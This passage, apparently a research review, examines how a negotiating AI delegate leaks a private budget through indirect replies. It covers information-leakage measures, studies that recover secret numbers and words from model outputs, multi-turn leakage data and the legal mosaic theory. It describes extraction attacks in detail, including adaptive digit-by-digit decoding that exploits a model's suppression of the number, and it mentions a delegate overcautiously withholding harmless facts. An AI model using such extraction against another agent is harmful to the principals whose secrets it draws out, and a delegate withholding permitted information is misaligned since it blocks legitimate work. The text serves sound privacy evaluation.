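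*Guessing advantage* is how much the evidence raises the adversary's chance of guessing the secret correctly. Before the reply, the dealer's best guess is $6,900, which is right for 40% of cafés. Afterwards, the dealer guesses $7,900 if the reply is "slightly over" and $6,900 if it is "far too much", and is right for 60% of cafés.

*Remaining entropy* is the uncertainty that is left after the reply, measured in Shannon's bits and averaged over the possible replies.

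*Min-entropy leakage* converts the chance of a correct guess into bits. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) calls the chance of guessing a secret in one try its *vulnerability*, *V*, and defines min-entropy as log₂(1/*V*). The leakage is the fall in min-entropy, which here is log₂(0.6/0.4).

*Gain-based leakage*, or *g-leakage*, depends on what a guess is worth to the adversary. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced it for cases where an adversary benefits from coming close to the secret, learning a part or property of it, or having several tries. For the dealer, the natural gain is profit. Before the reply, the dealer's best offer is $6,900, which every café accepts, and its profit is $900. If the reply is "slightly over", the best offer rises to $7,900 and the profit to $1,900.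 If the reply is "far too much", both stay the same. The average profit after the reply is therefore 0.3 × 1,900 + 0.7 × 900 = $1,200.

| Measure | Before the reply | After the reply | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct guess | 40% | 60% | 20 percentage points |
| Entropy | 1.85 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Min-entropy | 1.32 bits | 0.74 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Dealer's average profit | $900 | $1,200 | $300, or 0.42 bits |

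The 0.42 bits in the last row is log₂(1,200/900), which puts the gain on the same scale as the other measures. The $300 comes entirely from the buyers, since every café still gets a machine.

These figures are averages over all four kinds of café. When the café with $8,400 to spend says "slightly over", the final offer rises from $6,900 to $7,900, so the reply costs it $1,000. Yet the dealer's best guess at this café's budget, $7,900, is wrong. Under a test that counted only exact guesses, the delegate would appear to have kept its secret.

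Counting exact guesses is only one choice of gain function. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) treats min-entropy leakage as the special case in which an exact guess earns the adversary 1 and any other guess earns 0. A gain function that also credited guesses within $500 would count $7,900 as a success. One that allowed two guesses would show the dealer's success rising from 70% to 100%, because each reply leaves only two possible limits.

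Shannon entropy can also mislead because it is an average. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that this suits a channel that people use many times, but an adversary may see only one output or a few. Smith demonstrates the problem with two computer programs, and in one version of the example the secret is any of 65,536 equally likely numbers. The first program prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise reveals only that it is not. The second always prints the last three binary digits. By Shannon's measure, the first leaks about 2.2 bits and the second leaks 3. But an adversary that sees the output can guess the secret about one time in eight with the first program, and one time in 8,192 with the second. A delegate that reveals its exact budget in one conversation out of eight resembles the first program, and an average in bits would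 make it look safer than it is.

An evaluator may not know what the dealer wants to gain, but can still limit the possible leakage using a result nicknamed the "miracle" theorem, described in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*. Whatever the gain function, a set of replies can leak no more than the most it can leak in min-entropy. If the gain is never negative, a delegate that can give only two different replies can therefore at most double the dealer's expected gain, and six such replies can multiply it by at most 64. The limit is of little use for a delegate that writes freely, because it can choose from an enormous number of possible messages.

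### The guess a dealer could make anyway

The dealer in this example guesses correctly 60% of the time, but past sales account for 40 of those percentage points, and the delegate is responsible only for the other 20. If 95% of cafés had a limit of $6,900, an adversary that never read the conversation would be right 95% of the time, so accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the delegate leaked anything. Comparing the 60% with a random choice among four limits, which is right 25% of the time, would attribute 35 points to the delegate instead of 20.

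The right baseline is therefore the best guess the dealer could make without the conversation, using everything else the dealer could know, such as the café's size and the usual price of the machine. An evaluator can measure this baseline by giving the same adversary the public information but not the transcript. The test should also include cases where the secret is absent, to catch false alarms like those in the audit by Das and colleagues.

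A dealer's outside information may be wrong. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone extended min-entropy leakage to include the adversary's beliefs, because what people find on social networks, forums and blogs is often inaccurate, misleading or outdated. If the dealer has read an old post about the café's debts and thinks the café is nearly broke, the same "slightly over" may raise the dealer's offer by much more than a baseline built on accurate sales records would predict.

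### Stories written around a secret word

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested leakage in writing unrelated to the secret. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the secret word, so a text search would have found no leaks. Another copy of the same model then read two stories and had to choose which one was written by a model that had been given a particular word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

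In a second version, the instructions told the writer to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret.

| Model | Correct when told not to reveal the word | Correct when told to avoid its theme |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
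| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

When its secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described someone finding a stringed instrument and a bow. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to avoid the theme of "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast.

Accuracy far below 50% is also a leak. With GPT-5.4 under the stricter instruction, the reader chose the wrong story 91% of the time, so anyone who knew to reverse its answers would be right 91% of the time. The writer had avoided the secret so strongly that its story looked less related to the word than an unrelated story did. Only DeepSeek's result was close enough to 50% to be explained by chance.

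In another test on the same models, Holtzman and West gave the reader up to 20 guesses to name the word. It succeeded for 45 of 210 stories under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the stricter one. Avoiding the theme made the word much harder to name, but the stories still depended on it, so this test alone would have overstated how well the stricter instruction worked. The test with two choices is more relevant to a bargaining delegate, because a dealer often needs to know only whether the budget is nearer $7,000 or $8,400.

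The comparison also depends on which model reads the stories. Claude Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself. A test with a weak reader can therefore make a delegate look safer than it is. Holtzman and West also found that when they showed the stories in only one order, DeepSeek chose the first one 76% of the time, wherever the secret was. They removed this bias by showing every pair in both orders.

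Several stories read together can reveal more than a single story does. Under the stricter instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even for secrets such as "copper" and "entropy". The one story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. That setting would not seem suspicious on its own, but a reader who knew the model's habit could work out the word from the missing lighthouse.

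Short jokes leaked nothing, with results near chance, between 46% and 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke for 11 of the 15 secrets, so the joke could not reveal which of those 11 it held. Five-paragraph essays also stayed near chance for four of the five models. Bargaining messages are probably closer to essays than to stories, and a budget is a different kind of secret from a single evocative word. Still, the joke results support having an agent give the same reply to every price, whatever the limit.

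### Numbers recovered from ordinary replies

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a secret number, such as a budget, can be recovered from replies that never state it. They put a random number in a model's instructions, with an order to keep it private, and then made harmless requests such as "list 20 random four-digit numbers". All eight models in the study refused to reveal the number when asked directly. The researchers repeated this with many other secrets and trained a small language model, the *decoder*, to predict the secret from the replies. They then tested the decoder on secrets it had not been trained on.

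For two-digit numbers, the decoder recovered the whole secret every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nearly always from several others. For four-digit numbers, it succeeded 82% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a random guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. With Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, it did no better than chance at four digits or more. These are best cases, because Fairoze and colleagues reported the most successful combination of request and decoder for each model.

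The two-digit results are also easier to achieve than they look. There are only 100 two-digit numbers, and every test value appeared in the decoder's training data, though in different replies. Very few of the four-digit test values did, so the decoder must have learned a general pattern to recover those.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from *suppression*, in which a model told to protect a number avoids writing it. Suppose the secret is 7318. In a list of 100 random four-digit numbers, nobody would notice its absence. But if the attacker already has the first three digits and asks for 100 numbers starting with 731, only ten numbers are possible, and a missing 7318 is conspicuous. The most successful attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked this way, predicting one digit from each reply and building it into the next request. It succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 44% when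 the requests were fixed. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, adapting the requests made the attack less successful.

Fairoze and colleagues placed several other numbers of the same length beside the secret in the instructions. The decoder recovered those numbers no more often than chance, which supports their explanation.

Stronger confidentiality instructions sometimes made the secret easier to recover. With Claude Opus 4.6 and a two-digit secret, the decoder got 64% of digits right under a long formal confidentiality policy, 43% under the standard instruction and 5% under a single line asking the model to keep the number private. Chance was 10%. GPT-5.4 followed a similar trend, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording. These comparisons used only ten held-back secrets. The decoder was also trained only on replies under the standard instruction, so one trained on replies under the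 single-line version might do better.

Leaving out the instruction is not necessarily safer for the café's owner. In MAGPIE, agents given an explicit list of private facts leaked less in what they said, and a dealer can use a plain hint far more easily than a statistical trace.

Most of this leakage occurred only in response to requests for numbers. Open-ended requests and short conversations revealed almost nothing about longer secrets. A dealer who asked the café's delegate for a hundred random numbers would seem strange, though a delegate trained to be helpful might comply.

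Models' replies to ordinary requests revealed something about a single secret digit. Fairoze and colleagues took 178 real user requests from a public collection of chats, deleted every digit from the models' replies and trained decoders on the remaining text. A decoder that used the text's meaning identified Claude Opus 4.6's digit in 61% of 80 test cases, compared with 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, the best clue was the length of the replies. To check that the decoders had not found patterns in noise, the researchers retrained them with the secrets shuffled among the replies, and accuracy fell to chance.

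### Traces of a user's memories

The last of these experiments used facts about a person instead of numbers. Fairoze and colleagues took 15 remembered facts about a fictional person in the CIMemories test. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of the facts and had it write ordinary messages, such as an explanation to an employer. They then tested whether two adversaries could tell which facts it had seen. One adversary was a small model trained on such messages, and the other was a general-purpose language model that looked for facts stated in the text.

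For a yes/no question like this, guessing advantage is the share of present facts that the adversary detects minus the share of absent facts that it wrongly reports as present. The trained adversary scored 0.319 and the text judge scored 0.058. From one message, the trained adversary detected that Claude had been told about two books on adoption, though the message never mentioned them.

The gap is smaller when both adversaries have the same false-positive rate. The trained adversary detected 64% of the facts that were present, but it also reported 32% of those that were absent. The text judge detected 8% and wrongly reported 2.4%. When Fairoze and colleagues limited the trained adversary to the same 2.4% false-positive rate, it detected only 14% of the facts present, still 1.7 times as many as the judge. The test also shows only that a fact influenced the message. Recovering an unknown value,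 such as a salary, would take many more such tests.

### What these attacks assume

The decoder for numbers always predicts a fixed number of digits, so whoever uses it has to know how long the secret is. For the café this is easy, since a dealer knows that the budget for such a machine has four digits. The instructions also have to name the protected value, because a general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid.

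The attacker must know which model the delegate uses, or train on several likely ones, and must first collect many examples. The 82% result took 200,000 training requests, which Fairoze and colleagues price at about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. A dealer would send these requests to the same model through its public service, using made-up secrets, and would then need only a few replies from the café's delegate. The cost is too high for one espresso machine, but a large seller could use the decoder against every buyer whose agent runs on that model.

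Unlike random numbers, most real budgets are round figures, which could help the attack by leaving fewer possibilities. But a delegate has reasons to mention many prices near its limit, and these could hide the gap left when it avoids stating the limit itself. No one appears to have tested this kind of decoder on bargaining transcripts.

### A test for a bargaining delegate

To test the café's delegate, an evaluator could run it many times with budgets drawn from a realistic range, keeping its other instructions the same. The dealer would follow the same questioning plan each time, adapting to the answers. The evaluator would train an inference adversary on most of the conversations and keep the rest for testing. A strong language model without special training should also read the test conversations, since it may catch hints that a small trained decoder misses.

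The results should include the adversary's accuracy with the transcript, its accuracy with public information alone, and the difference between the two. When the secret is a budget, the typical error in dollars is more informative than the number of exact guesses. Alavi and Nozari's slope, which measures how much the estimate rises as the true limit rises, is useful for the same reason. The evaluator should also save the adversary's estimate after every turn to show when the leak happened.

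Remaining entropy needs more care, because an evaluator can estimate it only through a particular adversary. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both leaked every two-digit secret, yet the lowest estimates of remaining entropy were 2.06 bits for Claude and 0.54 for Gemini, compared with 6.64 bits in the original secret. An adversary can guess correctly while still giving other values a fair probability. For GPT-5.4 nano, the estimate under various instructions was above 10 bits, which is more uncertainty than the secret contained. The adversary had assigned high probability to wrong values, so a uniform guess would have done better.

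The evaluator can measure how much money a leak costs the principal by having a dealer make its final offer twice, once after reading the conversation and once with only the public information. The difference between the two offers is the cost of the leak. A separate program should choose the most profitable offer in each case, because an AI dealer that uses the evidence badly would make the cost look smaller than it is.

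The report should give the number of deals beside these figures, since a delegate can avoid leaks by failing to negotiate. With explicit privacy instructions in MAGPIE, Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick leaked much less than GPT-4 but never reached a full agreement. GPT-4 reached one in 9.2% of tasks, more than any other model. A café would want to compare delegates that close a similar share of deals.

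The number of conversations limits what these tests can show. If the adversary's true accuracy is 60%, a test of 20 conversations could easily give a figure anywhere from 40% to 80%, while a test of 400 would usually give one between 55% and 65%. Detecting rare but severe leaks also takes a large test. A delegate that states its whole budget in one conversation out of 100 has an 82% chance of never doing so in a test of 20 conversations, and a 5% chance in a test of 300.

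## Whether leakage grows with the length of a conversation

Gradual extraction is worth a dealer's time only if the delegate keeps revealing things after the first few messages. Several experiments from 2026 recorded leaks turn by turn, and they mostly found more leaks near the start than later. Whether this is evidence against gradual extraction depends on what each experiment counted.

### Per-turn, cumulative and inferable leakage

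*Leakage per turn* is the new private information the delegate reveals in one message. *Cumulative leakage* is the number of different private facts it has revealed so far. *Inferable leakage* is what a reader could work out from all the messages together, including facts that aren't stated in any message.

A delegate that states three private facts in its first message and one in each of the next two leaks less per turn after the first, but the total still rises from three to five. Such a total can never fall, so a rise is weak evidence of how dangerous later turns are. How fast the total is still rising late in the conversation matters more.

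Inferable leakage can grow while the other two stay at zero, as in the conversation about paperwork and delivery. If the dealer starts from an even spread between $5,000 and $10,000 and takes each answer at face value, it learns the following:

| Delegate's answer | Budgets still possible | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| It can approve a purchase over $8,000 itself | $8,000 to $10,000 | 1.3 bits |
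| $8,900 is more than it can spend | $8,000 to $8,900 | 1.2 bits |
| $8,500 is slightly over | $8,000 to $8,500 | 0.8 bits |

Each answer reveals less than the one before, but together the answers narrow the range of possible budgets to a tenth of its original width. A count of how often the agent states the budget would stay at zero throughout.

### When agents first disclose a secret

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied groups of agents doing routine work in companies, finance, healthcare and law for up to 20 turns. They ran each of 485 tasks twice, changing the secret's value between runs. The agents were coordinating, not bargaining, and the researchers scripted the type of each turn, such as handing over a task, justifying a decision or asking for confirmation.

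| Turns | First disclosures | Average per turn | Mean disclosed per run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 0.020 |
| 2 to 3 | 188 | 94 | 0.213 |
| 4 to 5 | 16 | 8 | 0.230 |
| 6 to 10 | 19 | 3.8 | 0.250 |
| 11 to 20 | 69 | 6.9 | 0.321 |

Since the researchers tracked one secret per run, the last figure means that agents disclosed it in about a third of runs. Turns 2 and 3 produced 60.5% of the first disclosures, and Ogundoyin and Ikram found no evidence of sustained accumulation. But the last ten turns still produced 22% of the first disclosures, nearly twice as many per turn as turns 6 to 10.

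The type of turn made a larger difference. When one agent asked another to confirm, deny or restate a particular value, the secret leaked 25.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for every other type of turn. Confirmation questions made up about 8% of turns but accounted for about 85% of first disclosures. The peak at turns 2 and 3 may therefore mainly reflect where those questions came in the script.

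A dealer needs a plausible figure before it can ask for confirmation. It starts with about 50 possible budgets, in steps of $100, and only five remain after the three answers in the first table. In bargaining, asking for confirmation, the most productive type of question, may therefore work best late in the conversation, after the dealer has narrowed the range.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for inferable leakage, where someone could recover the secret from a single source that did not disclose it, from two such sources together, or from what two agents had each seen. After manual review, they confirmed no cases in 179,098 tests. This is the best evidence here against aggregation, but the test required the true value itself and combined no more than two sources or two agents' views. A dealer that had narrowed the café's budget to within $500 would have counted as a failure to recover it.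 Ogundoyin and Ikram add that a more capable or adaptive adversary might still succeed.

### One turn compared with six

In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) turned the CIMemories test into conversations between two agents, each with its own store of remembered facts. One agent contacted the other about a task, such as negotiating with a landlord. The main results give the share of inappropriate facts that the first agent stated in full.

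For almost every model, leakage per turn peaked in the first or second turn and then declined. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that reasons before it answers, reached about 4.6% at turn 2 and fell to about 1.3% by turn 6. The version without reasoning peaked at about 4% in its first turn.

The researchers also compared whole conversations of one turn and six turns for three models, with and without an instruction to protect personal information:

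| Model | No privacy instruction, 1 turn | No privacy instruction, 6 turns | Privacy instruction, 1 turn | Privacy instruction, 6 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.58% | 4.95% | 1.89% | 2.80% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 2.39% | 2.36% | 2.05% | 1.98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55% | 0.77% | 0.54% | 0.80% |

(The paper's own table prints these rates ten times higher, which does not fit the rates in its text.)

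Sharma and colleagues conclude that leakage grows with conversation length mainly in reasoning models, but their figures support this for only one of the two reasoning models they tested. Leakage tripled for Qwen3-4B-Thinking but did not rise for Qwen3-8B-Thinking. It also rose 40%, from a low starting point, for Llama, which does not reason before responding. All three models are small, so the result may not apply to the models used in commercial negotiating agents.

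Longer conversations may also leak more because they give a model more chances to reveal something. In matched runs of one and six turns, the facts leaked in the first turn overlapped by only about 10%, so starting a new conversation may reveal as many new facts as continuing the old one. Repeated runs also produced more leaks in *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks involving email, documents and other applications. Running each task five times instead of once raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

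To separate the effect of length from the effect of repetition, researchers would have to compare one six-turn conversation with six separate one-turn conversations. The audit by Das and colleagues came close to this comparison, and found that an adaptive conversation yielded far more information than 100 unconnected attempts did.

### What clearing the history changed

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, studied assistants that look up passages in a document collection before each answer. The secrets were real email addresses and phone numbers from Enron's company emails, which were in the models' training data. An attacker sent ten scripted messages per conversation. The model could see the whole conversation in some runs, and only part of it or just the latest message in others.

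| Model | Only the latest message | One earlier turn kept | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.29 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.16 |

The figures are the average number of different addresses and phone numbers disclosed per conversation. Deleting the history before every turn reduced disclosure by 72% to 79%, but keeping even one earlier turn removed that benefit. Disclosure therefore did not rise steadily with the amount of history kept. Without the document search, deleting the history clearly reduced disclosure only for GPT-J-6B.

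As in the study of office work, the timing of leaks depended on the script. Without document search or history, Pythia-12B disclosed about 1.3 of its 1.9 items between turns 8 and 10. The messages at turns 8 and 10 named Enron. Khaderi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a turn's number from that of the message sent at that turn.

They counted an item only if it was missing from everything the model could see at that moment. In their main experiment, this rule excluded 29% to 53% of matches, nearly all of them addresses that the attacker had supplied. Evaluators of bargaining agents need a similar rule, because the dealer supplies most of the numbers and a delegate that repeats "$8,500" may only be quoting the dealer's offer.

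Clearing the history would probably protect the café much less, because the budget stays in the delegate's instructions. The delegate would also struggle to bargain without seeing the previous turn, since it would not know which offer the dealer meant by "that price."

### Growth over many sessions

In the experiment by Kaneko and colleagues, inferable leakage kept growing. After every fifth session, they tested what a model could infer from the whole record. The gap between agents with and without a memory generally widened over the 80 sessions. With Qwen3.8-27B, the agent with a memory leaked less than the one without for up to about half of the sessions, because its conversations were shorter and the record grew more slowly. A test of only 20 sessions could have suggested that memory reduces leakage with that model.

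The model was still making new inferences late in the experiment. In sessions 41 to 50 with agents that had a memory, it inferred 96 of every 1,000 attributes for the first time, while users stated 58 exactly for the first time. Counting only exact statements would have missed much of that growth. But every session began with a new request, which gave the user something new to talk about, and a negotiation over one espresso machine offers fewer new subjects.

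### Why bargaining may follow a different pattern

An agent starting an office task usually has to explain it, so the facts behind the task tend to come out early. The café's delegate likewise says at the start which machine it wants and when. Evidence about its limit comes later, as it responds to a series of prices, each of which the dealer can choose based on the previous reply.

The three turn-by-turn studies did not test a questioner of this kind. One attack in the Enron study added words from the model's last reply to its next message, but it still followed a fixed list of requests. Liu and colleagues tested networks of cooperating agents in which the attacker actively looked for information, and leakage levelled off by the third or fourth round. But they counted only the details the attacker recovered, not those it had partly narrowed down.

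Bargaining studies come closer to measuring a numerical estimate, but they don't include a counterpart who asks a series of questions to narrow it. Rani measured how well an observer could estimate a budget from a sequence of offers, and left adaptive counterparts and repeated negotiations to future work. In price negotiations run by Zhang and colleagues, the models' beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds, but nobody had given the models a plan for narrowing a range. None of these studies tracked how the range of possible budgets shrank from one question to the next.

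### When gradual questioning beats a direct attempt

The café example shows how well a direct question would have to work. Suppose the question reveals the exact budget with some probability and otherwise reveals nothing. The dealer, whose cost is $6,000, starts with the same even spread of possible budgets and makes one final offer, which the delegate accepts if the price is within its budget. With no information, the dealer's average profit is $800, as calculated earlier for a single price of $8,000. If the dealer always knew the budget, its average profit would be $1,600.

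| Truthful answers to midpoint questions | Dealer's average profit | Success rate a direct question needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $913 | 14% |
| 2 | $1,178 | 47% |
| 3 | $1,370 | 71% |

The better method therefore depends on the delegate. If the rates that Juneja and colleagues found for direct requests (5.7% for GPT-4o and 82.5% for Llama 3 70B) held for budgets, one truthful answer would be more useful than a direct question to GPT-4o, but three such answers would be less useful than a direct question to Llama.

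The test for a bargaining delegate outlined earlier could settle this question by comparing several dealers, each allowed the same number of messages. One would ask for the budget at once and then talk about neutral matters. Another would spread indirect questions over the whole conversation. Gradual questioning would prove more effective if, across many conversations, it led to higher profits than direct questioning and the dealer's estimates of the budget kept improving in the later turns.

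The test by Zhang and colleagues already has part of this set-up, because they instruct a model to infer the other side's limit from prices and language and never to reveal its own. Researchers would have to replace the simulated counterpart, which follows set rules, with one that plans its questions.

They should also include a dealer that asks the direct question first and turns to indirect ones after a refusal. If the refusal does not make the delegate more guarded, the direct question uses only one message and might reveal the exact figure, so a real dealer would have little reason to skip it.

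## Aggregation as a harm in law and privacy theory

A dealer that asks only indirect questions may never get an answer that the café's owner would object to. Suppose the owner keeps only the budget private and lets the delegate discuss when the machine has to arrive, which other models the café considered and how it would like to pay. The delegate tells the dealer that the café opens in 12 days, and that the café also looked at two newer models and would like to put the whole purchase on its bank's starter business card.

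The dealer knows that the cheaper of those models costs $8,000, that both have a four-week waiting list, and that the card won't cover a purchase over $8,500. Neither of the newer models can arrive before the café opens, and if the café considers only machines it can afford, its limit is between $8,000 and $8,500. Although the delegate disclosed only what the owner had permitted, the dealer can now hold out for $8,000 with little risk of losing the sale, which is $800 more than the café would pay under an even split.

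Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong in a case like this and, if so, when. Most of their examples concern governments and personal data.

### The mosaic theory in secrecy law

American intelligence agencies have cited the danger of aggregation to justify withholding information. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War claimed that the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages, and the government refused to confirm or deny it. A federal appeals court accepted the refusal. It compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous-looking pieces, and reasoned that knowing whose messages the agency had acquired would help foreign governments work out what it was monitoring.

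In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), requesters used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to seek government records showing who had worked on MKULTRA, the CIA's research into controlling human behaviour. The Supreme Court allowed the agency to withhold the names of researchers who were intelligence sources. It also allowed the agency to withhold the names of their universities and other institutions, because someone who knew the project could often deduce the researcher from the institution.

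Lawyers call this argument the *mosaic theory*. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, considered it "essentially valid" but found that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse, so he wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly distinguished the undisputed idea that small facts can become significant in combination from lawyers' usual use of the theory to justify something, such as keeping a record secret.

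Almost any record could be the missing piece an adversary needs, and a judge usually can't check what the adversary already knows. An overcautious delegate could use the same reasoning to withhold the café's voltage. Unlike the judge, the café's owner can test whether the voltage helps reveal the budget, by having an inference adversary estimate the budget with and without it. If the estimates are equally good, the delegate has little reason to keep the voltage private.

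### The mosaic theory in search law

In cases about police searches, defendants use the mosaic theory against the government. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and courts traditionally judged an investigation one step at a time. Kerr (2012) explains in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that if no single step was a search, the amendment did not apply to the investigation.

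*United States v. Maynard* (2010) departed from this approach. Police had put a GPS tracker on a car driven by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, and recorded its location for 28 days. The appeals court held that this tracking was a search. It reasoned that anyone could have seen the car on a single trip, but no stranger would see all of its trips, and the whole set revealed things no single trip did. A woman's visit to a gynecologist reveals little about her, but that visit and a trip to a baby supply store a few weeks later together suggest that she is pregnant.

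Judge Sentelle disagreed, in a passage quoted by Lawfare. A driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy on a public road, he argued, and "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." He was adding up legal protection, not information, and information does not always add up so simply. If the dealer again starts with an even spread of possible limits from $5,000 to $10,000, it learns the following:

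| What the dealer learns | Limits still possible | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Only which models the café considered | $8,000 to $10,000 | 1.3 bits |
| Only how the café wants to pay | $5,000 to $8,500 | 0.5 bits |
| Both | $8,000 to $8,500 | 3.3 bits |

The two facts together reveal almost twice as much as the sum of what each reveals alone. The card alone rules out only the richest 30% of buyers, but it rules out three quarters of the buyers who remain once the dealer knows about the models.

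When the Supreme Court reviewed the case in *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority ruled on a narrower ground, that attaching the tracker to the car was a trespass. But five of the nine justices wrote or joined separate opinions that supported some form of the mosaic theory. Justice Alito asked whether the tracking went beyond what society expects of the police for that type of crime. Justice Sotomayor asked whether it let the government learn about people's beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will." In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records, but left open whether a shorter period would count. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) describes how lower courts divided over the theory.

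### Where a mosaic begins

Kerr objects that nobody can say when separate observations become a search. He asks whether 14 days of tracking, or 3.6, would be too long if 28 days is. A tracker that records for one hour a day over four weeks could count as 28 days of monitoring or as 28 hours. If the police follow a car for five days, give up, and follow it for another three days some years later, a court must decide whether to add the two periods. It must also decide whether to combine the tracker data with phone records, street camera footage and credit card statements. Kerr expects the technology to become obsolete before judges settle these questions. He would rather have them rule that certain steps are always searches.

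The café's owner would face the same problems when writing a rule for the delegate. The rule would have to specify how many answers are too many, whether Monday's answers still count on Thursday, and whether a remark about payment counts toward the same limit as a remark about delivery.

Some scholars have tried to answer the objection. Gray and Citron (2013), in *A Shattered Looking Glass*, explain that under the mosaic theory people can reasonably expect privacy in a certain quantity of information even if they expect none in its parts. This supports having a limit but doesn't determine where it should be. Bellovin (2014), in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*, describes a paper that uses machine learning to seek a scientific basis for the theory and the point at which a mosaic forms. Kerr criticised that paper too. A program can measure how much the data reveals, as an inference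 adversary does, but people still have to decide how much to allow.

That decision is easier for the café than for a court. A court needs a line that police officers can recognise in advance and that it can justify to everyone. The owner can choose an amount, such as $300, and tell the delegate to stop giving hints once a dealer could use them to raise its price by that much. Another owner could choose a different amount, and neither would have to defend it.

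The Supreme Court has since held, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), that the Fourth Amendment applies to phone location data whatever the quantity. Police investigating a bank robbery had made Google hand over location data for phones near the bank. According to Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud*, they narrowed 19 anonymous phones to nine and then to three, and only then got the owners' names. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, but the Court disagreed by six votes to three. One of its reasons, which the privacy scholar Daniel Solove points to on TeachPrivacy (2026), is that an officer cannot know in advance what surveillance will reveal.

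The law firm Stevens & Lee suggests in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the decision may effectively end the mosaic theory. Tokson welcomes the result but thinks the Court went too far by dismissing duration. He explains in Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) that duration matters little when police can search records of everyone's past movements and pick whichever hours they want. It matters more for video surveillance, where an officer may lawfully photograph a house from the sidewalk but perhaps not film it from a utility pole for months.

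The solution in *Chatrie* would not work for a bargaining delegate. A court can protect location data from the first minute because the police can still apply for a warrant. If the delegate protected the budget that strictly, it could not make an offer, since even a first bid reveals something about the budget. The café therefore has to decide how much the delegate may reveal.

### Solove on aggregation

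In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), Solove treats aggregation as a privacy problem separate from collecting or disclosing the individual facts. A person gives out details in different places and expects each recipient to know only a little about them. Someone who assembles the details upsets that expectation and gains power over that person. The assembled picture can also be wrong, because the details lose their original context.

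The Supreme Court recognised a similar problem in a 1989 case about FBI "rap sheets", which list a person's criminal record. The convictions were already public, but finding them meant searching courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court held that the FBI could refuse to release the rap sheets because there was a "vast difference" between those scattered records and a single computerised summary. Kerr notes that the appeals court in *Maynard* relied on this decision.

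Solove returned to the problem in 2013 to explain why consent protects people so poorly. They agree to one disclosure at a time, but the harm comes from combinations they can't foresee. The café's owner likewise gave three permissions that were each sensible in isolation, but never considered what a dealer could conclude from all three.

His account therefore explains how permitted disclosures can cause harm, but it only partly fits the café's case. The café gave all three facts to one dealer, which needed them to arrange the sale, so nobody collected them from scattered places without the owner's knowledge. The facts still gave the dealer power over the price.

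### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out another approach, *contextual integrity*, in *Privacy in Context* (2009). Under this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that suit the setting, not that it stays secret. Five parameters describe each movement, or *flow*: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the *transmission principle* (the condition under which it moves). For example, a patient (the sender and also the subject) tells a doctor (the recipient) about their symptoms (the type) in confidence (the principle). If the doctor then sells the same details to an employer, we judge the flow differently because the recipient and the principle have changed.

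An analyst judges a flow of information by comparing it with the established norms of its setting. A flow that breaks a norm is suspect but not automatically wrong, because norms can be unfair or out of date. The analyst then asks who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

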